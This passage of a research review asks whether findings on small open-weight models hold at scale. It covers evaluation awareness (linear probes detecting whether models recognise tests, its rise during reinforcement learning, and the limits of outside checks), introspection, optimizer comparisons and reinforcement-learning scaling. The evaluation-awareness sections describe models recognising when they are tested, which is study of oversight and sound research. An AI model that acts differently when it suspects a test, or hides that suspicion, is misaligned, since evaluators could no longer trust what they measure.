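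Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions as well as the largest did, but they were worse at acting on them. They were also worse at the tasks when the description was in the prompt, so part of the gap reflects general ability. Larger models did not always do better. Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters gave the right opposite 51% of the time, while the 13-billion version did so 31% of the time. When models had to combine facts from two documents, the best average score was 9%, from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA rather than the largest GPT-3.

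Academic groups can do this research. The training set was a few thousand short texts, and fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on them takes very little compute. In a toy exercise, a model of that size also used facts from such texts to earn a reward that a comparison model never discovered. But Berglund's team added the facts by fine-tuning because pretraining would have cost too much, and they warned that even near-perfect scores would not show a dangerous form of situational awareness.

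### Measuring a signal inside the model

The sharpest disagreement about size concerns evaluation awareness, and it depends on an instrument called a linear probe. Researchers run a model on example prompts that indicate a test and on others that indicate real use, record its hidden states at one layer, and calculate

direction = average hidden state for tests − average hidden state for real use

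probe score = hidden state for a new prompt · direction

A prompt scores high if its hidden state lies further along the direction from real use towards tests. Researchers repeat this for every layer.

They summarise the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt from real use. Suppose two test prompts score 5 and 3, and two real ones score 4 and 1. The test prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A probe no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A probe that gets less than 0.5 separates the prompts but ranks them backwards.

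*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) applied such probes to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Two later studies used Nguyen's method to measure how the signal changes with parameter count. They reached opposite conclusions, although both built their probes from the same 203 artificial examples and tested them on the same 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset.

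### A power law and its exceptions

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (September 2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues reported on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they took the layer where AUROC was furthest from 0.5 and plotted that distance against model size. They described the result as a power law, in which the distance grows in proportion to the parameter count raised to a fixed exponent, and suggested using it to forecast the behaviour of larger models.

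*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models from three families and found no such law. The table gives each model's best AUROC and the layer where it occurred, as a fraction of the model's depth. The last column gives the model's accuracy when Manek asked it directly whether each prompt came from a test.

| Model | Parameters | Best probe AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
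|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
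| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

As models get larger, the signal fluctuates in Qwen and falls in Gemma 2. With 200 prompts of each kind, the sampling error on an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.025, so Qwen's drop at 7 billion parameters is probably real, but the difference between its two largest models may not be.

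The disagreement comes mainly from the Qwen models. Chaudhary's team tested them but left them out of the main analysis because their results were anomalous. The paper's appendix reports that the signal in Qwen models did not grow with model size. The two studies therefore agree on the Qwen results but not on whether to include them. Chaudhary's team justified the exclusion by citing reports that Qwen models had seen test questions during training, but that evidence came largely from other benchmarks, such as maths tests. Manek checked the 400 prompts directly. Given the first part of a prompt, Qwen models reproduced the rest no better than other families did, and the prompts were less predictable than similar text for every model. Simple memorisation is therefore unlikely, although the training data may still have included a good deal of text about how people test AI.

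Leaving out a family because it doesn't fit the trend makes any trend look cleaner, and this one already had little support. Outside Qwen, Chaudhary's paper names only ten models: five sizes of Gemma 3, two of Phi-3, two of Llama 3.1 and one GPT-OSS. Only one of them, a Llama model, has more than 27 billion parameters. With so few sizes per family, differences in training can easily look like an effect of size. The paper draws a smoothed curve but reports no exponent, and a power law couldn't continue for long anyway, because the distance from 0.5 can never exceed 0.5.

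Smaller choices of method also affect the results. Chaudhary's team measured distance from 0.5, so a layer with an AUROC of 0.2 counts as a stronger signal than one with 0.75, while Manek took the highest AUROC. Both picked the best layer using the same prompts on which they reported the result, which favours larger models because they have more layers and so more chances of a high score by chance. When Chaudhary's team changed the template that marks the parts of a conversation, the signal in GPT-OSS changed substantially.

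Apart from Qwen, the studies share no models. Manek used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, while Chaudhary's team used Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Awareness could rise with size in one generation of Gemma and fall in another. Manek's results are enough to reject a law that holds for all open-weight models, but not to establish another, because Qwen was the only family with more than three sizes.

### What the early layers can contain

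Manek also found that in Qwen and Gemma 2, the best layer is near the end of most of the smaller models but much earlier in the largest. Chaudhary's team similarly found the strongest signal at layer 2 in the largest Qwen and layer 3 in the largest Gemma 3, but treated both as anomalies. Manek cautiously suggests that small models rely on surface cues, while larger ones represent the distinction more abstractly, which makes it available in early layers.

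This apparent change in the effect seems to have a more mundane explanation. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 means the first one. Manek recorded hidden states before each layer's attention step, and before the first such step the model has not yet combined any tokens. A probe there can respond only to which tokens a prompt contains, regardless of their order. It can't detect anything the model has worked out about its situation, though it may separate tests from real use quite well because benchmark questions tend to use different words from user requests.

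*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) gives further reason to suspect that models rely on surface cues. It tested how well 37 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, could classify transcripts as tests or real use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714. When some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, because it labelled almost anything in benchmark format as a test.

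### Recognising a test and acting on it

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's hidden states, but the model may never use it. Manek found the strongest signal in the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Nayan's team found almost the same value for that model, 0.860, the highest in its study. Yet when Manek asked the model directly, it did no better than chance, and 40% of its answers were unusable. Across Nayan's models, the strength of the internal signal did not predict how well a model recognised tests when asked.

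Most models don't mention being tested on their own. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every one, a probe on the best layer separated tests from real use with an AUROC above 0.7. Each model then answered 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty three times, and another model judged whether each response mentioned being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's responses did not. The few that did were hardly more likely than the rest to come from prompts that the probe had marked as tests. The largest model mentioned tests least often, in 0.17% of its responses.

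Both teams found that altering the signal can change what a model says, and Nayan's team also found that some models' safety-relevant behaviour depends on whether a request resembles a test. But these effects vary so much between models that a probe on a small model is a poor guide to what a large one will do.

Nayan's team found that training mattered more than size in predicting whether a model recognises tests. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.07 to AUROC, while instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. On that trend, instruction tuning raises AUROC as much as making the model about 5 to 270 times larger. Models with up to 2 billion parameters stayed near chance, so there may be a minimum size for recognising tests, but it is well within academic reach.

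### Awareness that grows during training

The largest recorded changes in evaluation awareness occurred during training, while the model's size stayed fixed, so size can't explain them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported a reinforcement-learning run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case from Anthropic, in which the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such awareness rose from 20% to 80% over training. Because these rates depend on what a model writes down, training may have made the models better at recognising tests or only more inclined to mention them.

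OLMo 3's checkpoints are public, so outsiders can look for the same pattern in them, as Heidari's team did for the versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The probe already worked on the pretrained models, improved after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and then stayed about the same. Between pretraining and the final version, the share of responses with any hint of awareness rose from 0.5% to 3.2% in the smaller model and from 0.9% to 6.1% in the larger.

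However, nearly all of that increase consists of remarks the judge rated weak or ambiguous. Clear statements fell in the larger model from 0.53% of responses (about 16) to 0.13% (about 4). OLMo 3 therefore doesn't reproduce what the companies saw. It may be too small, or its reinforcement learning may have been too short or of the wrong kind. To find out which, researchers would have to repeat the reinforcement learning with different settings, which few universities can afford at 32 billion parameters.

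### Introspection

Introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal state, is another form of self-knowledge that might require a very capable model. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude models as they ran, then asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, did best, but identified the concept only about a fifth of the time. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, so the result can't be tied to a parameter count.

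A related experiment on an open-weight model shows how easily a replication could go wrong. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) disturbed the internal values of the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo 3.1 while it processed a sentence. The model could locate a disturbance accurately, but it rarely said yes when asked whether there had been one.

Earlier checkpoints help explain this. After supervised fine-tuning, the model said yes more often as the disturbance grew stronger. The next stage, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, made it say yes less often, even to unrelated questions that had no correct answer. So the model had become more reluctant to say yes in general, but its ability to detect a disturbance had not declined. A researcher who tested only the final version, and only by asking it, would have wrongly reported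 that the effect was missing.

The experiment shows that failures on small models need a check that doesn't depend on the model's tendency to answer. It isn't a full repeat of Lindsey's work, because random noise has no meaning to identify, so it leaves open whether open-weight models of this size can identify an inserted concept.

### How much is missing, and what outsiders can check

Recognising a test does not appear to be a missing effect, because closed frontier models are not far ahead of open-weight ones. Li and colleagues compared 12 models by asking each whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The four open-weight models had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.81, within the eight closed models' range of 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and newer closed models did better than older ones from the same company. The gap between the best open-weight and the best closed model is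 0.08, about as much as a poor choice of questions can lower a model's score in the same benchmark. Li's team reduced that problem by choosing questions separately for each model.

So the models that academics can run are able to recognise a test when asked. They are more likely to lack the tendency to suspect a test without prompting and take that suspicion into account. Heidari's team mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced such suspicions too often. None of the six open-weight models did anything close to this, although they faced different tests. This is probably the best example in this debate of a missing effect that matters for safety. But the frontier models differ from the open-weight ones in reinforcement learning as well as size, and no study has separated the two. Small laboratories may be limited less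 by the lack of a large model than by the lack of means to train one with this kind of reinforcement learning.

Outsiders can't settle the question on closed models because they can't apply probes or compare checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. They can only ask the model, and Li's team notes that this assumes honest answers, which nobody has verified. Asking may also raise suspicions the model would not otherwise have had. The transcripts of real use come from public collections and may not resemble what a company's customers send. If a company trained its model to stop mentioning tests, outsiders would see less voiced awareness but couldn't tell whether the model had also stopped recognising tests.

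## Do small-scale comparisons of training methods hold at larger scale?

University groups often compare training methods by training small models with each and checking which reaches the lowest loss. The result is useful to others only if the same method also does better in larger models and longer runs. At that scale, its advantage may shrink, or the ranking may flip.

When a method's advantage shrinks in larger models, model size may not be the cause. The researchers may have tuned one method better than the other at the larger size, or compared the two before training had finished. These explanations are hard to tell apart. Two groups studying optimizers, for example, ran nearly the same comparison and got different answers.

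### Optimizers that treat a layer as a matrix

AdamW, the most common optimizer (the algorithm that updates a model's parameters), computes each parameter's update separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo use the fact that a layer's parameters form a matrix. Any matrix is a combination of independent patterns, each with its own strength. Muon keeps the patterns in the gradient but sets all their strengths to 1.

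In this invented example, the gradient has strength 2 in the pattern its two rows share and 0.2 in the pattern in which they differ. The steps shown have not yet been multiplied by the learning rate.

| | Gradient | AdamW's first step | Muon's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1.1, 0.9 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

AdamW's first step depends only on the sign of each entry, so both rows move identically and the difference between them is lost from the update. Muon's step contains both patterns in equal amounts, so the model can also learn from the weaker pattern.

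Developers of new optimizers have often claimed that their methods train models twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, defining speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss divided by the number the other optimizer needs. Much of the claimed advantage came from comparisons with poorly tuned AdamW baselines. Several earlier papers had borrowed their AdamW settings from GPT-3, and changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

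When every optimizer was tuned, none gave a speed-up above 1.4 times. The matrix-based optimizers reached 1.3 to 1.4 times in the smaller models, but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the gain no longer appeared in benchmark scores. After training on 193 billion tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.15 on ten tests and the Muon model 66.98. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

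### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Few groups can search for the best hyperparameters on a large model, so most find good settings on a small one and use them to calculate settings for the large one. This is called hyperparameter transfer. The best-known rules for it are μP, short for maximal update parametrization. They mainly concern a model's width, the number of values in its hidden state. They are designed so that each update changes a layer's output by about the same amount, however wide the layer is.

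AdamW moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate. Every output of a layer is a sum over all its inputs, and the changes caused by an update tend to add up instead of cancelling. So

change in output ≈ width × learning rate × typical input

With a typical input of 1, a width of 512 and a learning rate of 0.004, an AdamW step changes the output by about 2. At a width of 2,048, the same learning rate changes it by about 8, and lowering the rate to 0.001 brings the change back to about 2. AdamW's learning rate should therefore be proportional to 1/width. Muon's steps have a strength of 1 in every pattern whatever the size of the matrix, so its learning rate should stay the same in square hidden layers. Applying AdamW's rule to Muon would make its steps four times too small at a width of 2,048.

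Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, worked out such rules for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo. They tuned each optimizer extensively on a 190-million-parameter model, then used the rules to set up models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, with the same widths and depths as Wen's. All three optimizers kept a speed-up of around 1.4. When they left the learning rate and weight decay unchanged as models grew, the speed-up quickly vanished. When they gave Muon the rule that suits AdamW, its speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1, close to what Wen's team had reported.

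Both studies had to measure very small differences in loss. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, an exponent that Qiu's team takes from earlier work, then for small changes

percentage change in compute ≈ percentage change in loss / 0.05

A 2% change in loss therefore corresponds to a change of about 40% in compute. (The exact figure for a 2% reduction is 50%, because the approximation is less accurate for larger changes.) By the same power law, a speed-up of 1.4 lowers the loss by 1.7% and a speed-up of 1.1 lowers it by 0.5%. The two teams' estimates differ by about 1.2% of the loss, and a slightly wrong learning rate can easily raise the loss by that much.

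### The role of weight decay

At every step, weight decay removes a small fraction of each parameter:

fraction removed = learning rate × decay setting

Qiu's team found that the fraction of each weight that weight decay removes per step should shrink in proportion to 1/width for all the optimizers it tested. With AdamW this happens automatically, because the learning rate already shrinks that way. Muon's learning rate stays the same as width grows, so researchers have to lower the decay setting. If they don't, wide models trained with Muon get too much weight decay while those trained with AdamW don't, and Muon's advantage appears to fade with size.

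Something like this may have happened in Wen's experiments. After thorough searches on smaller models, the team judged that only Muon's learning rate needed adjusting for model size, whereas for AdamW it adjusted four settings, including weight decay. The team then checked its predicted AdamW settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters and found that they came within 0.003 of the best loss. It reports no similar check for Muon, so it is unclear whether Muon's settings were equally good.

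Later work by Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, is consistent with this. They again measured a gain of about 10% for Muon with ordinary weight decay at 1.2 billion parameters. They then replaced weight decay with Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant and makes every update a fixed fraction of that size. Muon's gain rose to 20–30% and increased with longer training. The best learning rate also shifted less across the depths and widths they tested, by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball compared with 2 to 4 without it.

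Hyperball is a different training method, so this doesn't prove that ordinary Muon keeps its full advantage when properly tuned. Weight decay isn't the whole explanation either. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) credits suitable scaling of weight decay for the larger gains in Qiu's study, but Qiu's team found that scaling the learning rate mattered about as much. When the team applied AdamW's learning-rate rule to Muon, the speed-up fell below 1.1, even with weight decay scaled with width. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) also reports that without μP-type rules, Muon's best learning rate shifts as models get deeper.

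A much smaller experiment shows how unequal tuning can reverse a trend. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026), an independent researcher with one modest GPU, compared Muon's ordinary weight decay with a version that weakens as the learning rate falls. The new version appeared to give a compute speed-up of 1.52 when both used the same settings, but the speed-up was 1.03 after each was tuned separately. Xin then repeated the comparison on larger mixture-of-experts models, with size measured by the parameters active on any one token. The gaps below are in bits per byte, a measure of loss.

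| Active parameters | Gap with shared settings | Gap after tuning both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 |

Someone using shared settings would have reported a large advantage that shrinks with model size, but in the tuned comparison the advantage was tiny and grew. The growth is uncertain because the two larger sizes had one run per setting and some of the best settings lay outside the range Xin tried. Still, the example shows that a downward trend can come from tuning alone, even when the real trend is upward.

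### Muon above 1.4 billion parameters

Evidence from models larger than those in these studies is encouraging for Muon but doesn't give a reliable estimate of its speed-up. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, with a variant called MuonClip. This variant scales down the query and key weights when attention logits grow too large, a kind of instability that Wortsman's team reproduced in small models. Kimi K2 shows that a modified Muon can train a very large model, but without a matching model trained with AdamW, nobody can calculate how much compute it saved.

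The Hyperball paper directly compares Muon with Hyperball to AdamW at 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, and Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower. This appears to count against the earlier forecast that Muon would fall behind at around this size, but that forecast was for ordinary Muon, without Hyperball. The team also chose the settings for both runs by hand, a practice Wen's first paper warned against.

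In Qiu's speed comparison, the largest model was only three times as wide as the smallest, and the team cautions that μP may need correcting when width grows more than tenfold. Earlier, larger experiments by other researchers found that μP can set AdamW's learning rate considerably too high. Developers also haven't settled on one rule for Muon. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), on training large mixture-of-experts models, adjusts Muon's steps to match the typical size of AdamW's, a method that Qiu's team considers incorrect.

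A test at 7 billion parameters would take about 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP per optimizer at 20 tokens per parameter, or 136 days on four A100s at 40% of their rated speed. This assumes one run per optimizer, with settings fixed in advance. A typical academic group can test the rules up to about 1.4 billion parameters, where a run at the same token ratio takes five or six days, but has to extrapolate beyond that.

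### An advantage that grows with compute

Researchers can also underestimate a method by testing it on small models. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this gain by changing one component of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much compute it took to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold.

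The individual gains also overlapped. A model with all the changes, including the switch to the transformer, was only 7.9 times more efficient than the old design, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Gundlach's team estimated from other papers that the improvements it hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10. At small scale, the team could therefore account for a factor of less than 100 out of the 22,000-fold improvement.

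Much of the missing gain may come from the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The team compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss, assuming that neither could get below a loss of 1.9. At 3.4 above that floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At 2.5 above it, which takes more training to reach, the LSTM needed 29 times as much.

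Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level the team uses for 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers. Dividing compute between parameters and text by Hoffmann's rule instead of Kaplan's multiplies that gain by 3.7, and the remaining improvements multiply it by about 2.6. The combined gain is 3,360-fold, and Ho's estimate is 6.5 times larger. The team suggests that better training data, other untested improvements or errors in its own trends could explain the difference.

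The study itself relies heavily on small experiments, with transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters. If the largest trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it used about 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 figure is some 130,000 times higher. Over that range, an error of 0.1 in the exponent of the transformer's advantage would change the predicted gain more than threefold. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two main changes still account for most of the total if the difference between the two exponents is off by 25%. They also acknowledge that better hyperparameters might improve the LSTM's scaling, which few researchers have studied.

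Even if the extrapolation is right, a small laboratory would still have chosen the better design, because the transformer was already well ahead at the lowest compute level, though the laboratory would have underestimated its lead. Gundlach's team also found that transformers with and without the main improvements made after 2017 scaled at almost the same rate, so small-scale comparisons of those changes held up within the range tested. The team warns that some methods might lose at small scale and win at large scale, but its experiments include no example.

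### Crossing curves in reinforcement learning

Examples of such crossings do exist in reinforcement learning. In the version that developers use to improve reasoning, a model writes many solutions to problems with known answers, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how the pass rate, the share of solutions that are correct, improves with compute. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours at Meta and produced a training recipe called ScaleRL. They described each run with an S-shaped curve:

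pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^B)

The ceiling is the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited training. The midpoint is the amount of compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the pass rate rises.

In an example with invented numbers, two recipes both start at a pass rate of 0 and have B = 1. Recipe 1 has a ceiling of 0.50 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and recipe 2 has a ceiling of 0.61 and a midpoint of 3,000 GPU-hours.

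| GPU-hours | Pass rate, recipe 1 | Pass rate, recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 8,100 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 16,000 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The curves cross where 0.50 × (compute + 3,000) = 0.61 × (compute + 1,000), at about 8,100 GPU-hours. A group that stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose recipe 1, which is the correct choice for every budget up to the crossing. Four GPUs take 42 days to reach 4,000 GPU-hours and 84 days to reach the crossing.

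Several such crossings occurred in the real experiments. Training with small batches made faster progress at first, but training with larger batches overtook it. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the final pass rate. In these comparisons, "scale" means the compute spent on reinforcement learning, since the model stayed the same size. A small laboratory could therefore reproduce such a crossing with a small model if it trained for long enough.

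If a training curve is predictable enough, researchers may not need to run every recipe to the end. Khatri's team trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, fitted a curve to the first half, and found that the second half followed the prediction closely. The team made similar forecasts from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours. But these forecasts extend only to twice the compute used for the fit, and they work for stable recipes. The team usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because early results made the fit unreliable, and three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02. A group limited to 500 GPU-hours per run can't use the method in this form.

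The benefit of a change also depends on the rest of the recipe, so a correct comparison may not carry over to another recipe even at the same model size and compute. Calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe. Removing that change from the finished recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although the higher precision still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model.

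University researchers have since done similar work. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, from UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, used about 120,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips. They trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and asked how to divide a fixed number of attempted solutions:

total attempts = problems per update × attempts per problem × updates

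With 32 problems per update and a budget of about a million attempts, a group can make 8 attempts per problem and 4,096 updates, or 512 attempts per problem and 64 updates. The team found that few attempts per problem gave faster early progress but a lower plateau. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. On easier problems, 512 attempts eventually did best, and using as many as 2,048 brought no further improvement.

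The researchers work at universities, but their compute budget was far larger than is typical, and four H200s would need more than three years to supply it. Their results are still useful to smaller groups because the best setting followed a regular curve as the budget grew. However, where that curve levels off depends on the model and the problems, so a group can't simply copy 512.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

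Short runs may also explain part of a disagreement about what reinforcement learning can teach. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after such training on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

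pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The trained models did better at small k, but the original models overtook them at large k. A made-up example with two problems shows how both can be true.

| | Success per attempt, problem 1 | Success per attempt, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training made this model much more reliable on one problem but removed its small chance of solving the other. Yue and colleagues found that the original models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, and concluded that the original model limits what this training can achieve. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, could teach new ways of reasoning.

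ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, reached a different conclusion with longer training. As Khatri and colleagues describe it, the project used 16,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to more than five months on four GPUs, to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of reasoning tasks. It reported solution strategies beyond the abilities of the original model. A model of that size is small enough for academics to use, so if the result is right, model size doesn't explain why earlier studies missed the effect. They may have trained for too short a time. But ProRL also used special measures to keep training stable, so its result can't be attributed to longer training alone.

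Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest another reason for the disagreement. On hard problems, they found that more attempts per problem increased the range of problems the model could solve. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 3% chance of finding at least one correct solution to learn from in 16 attempts, and a 64% chance in 512. A run with few attempts could easily miss this improvement and make reinforcement learning look more limited than it is.

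Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. By Yue's standard, a solution that the original model finds once in 500 attempts was already within its abilities. For someone who runs the model only once, raising the chance of success on each attempt to 90% adds an ability the model didn't usefully have. To show a new ability by Yue's stricter standard, researchers would have to give the original model a very large number of attempts and find that it still fails on problems that the trained model solves. They would also have to check the reasoning, because a model can sometimes guess a numerical answer correctly.

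### Telling a real reversal from a bad comparison

A reversal is convincing if researchers tuned both methods at each scale, let every run finish, and still saw the ranking change. Wen's first study contains a good candidate. Muon was the best optimizer at 20 to 80 training tokens per parameter, but SOAP overtook it at 160 in the 130-million-parameter model. The team had tuned every setting of both optimizers for that model at each amount of text, so poorly tuned weight decay is unlikely to explain the reversal.

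This reversal came from training models of the same size on more text, and an academic group could have found it. Training a model with 130 million parameters on 160 tokens per parameter takes about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or nine hours on four A100s at 40% of their rated speed. Searching for settings takes far longer than any single run, as Lourie and colleagues also found for very small models.

The evidence for reversals between architectures is weaker. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten designs at sizes from about 15 million to 40 billion parameters and reported that the best design changed with scale. One of the ten was the Evolved Transformer, which was produced by an automated search. The table compares its loss with the ordinary transformer's.

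| Size class | Transformer, parameters | Transformer, loss | Evolved Transformer, parameters | Evolved Transformer, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 million | 2.47 | 19 million | 2.45 |
| Small | 60 million | 2.02 | 79 million | 2.04 |
| Base | 223 million | 1.75 | 218 million | 1.79 |
| XL | 2.9 billion | 1.49 | 2.2 billion | 1.55 |

The Evolved Transformer is ahead of the ordinary transformer by only 0.02 at the smallest size and behind at the others. But the models in each pair differ in size, and Tay's team trained all the designs with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule, which may have suited the ordinary transformer better as models grew. The growing gap is good evidence that the Evolved Transformer scaled worse with these settings, but not that it would scale worse with the settings that suit it best.

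Comparisons made partway through training can also mislead. Researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss then drops quickly, by different amounts for different optimizers. Wen's team saw loss curves cross several times during this phase. Hyperball also started slightly behind ordinary weight decay and moved ahead only as the learning rate fell. A small laboratory can avoid this error by planning shorter runs that include the final phase, instead of cutting long runs off early.

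Hardware can affect how optimizers rank even when the models are the same size. A benchmark by Semenov and colleagues found that the optimizers Mars and AdEMAMix beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found Muon ahead of Mars. Wen's team thinks batch size explains most of the difference. Semenov's most thorough tests used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, which suit a machine with a few GPUs, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, and Mars and AdEMAMix are designed to average out noise. If that explanation is right, a group with four GPUs could correctly identify the best optimizer for its own machine and still recommend the wrong one for a large cluster.
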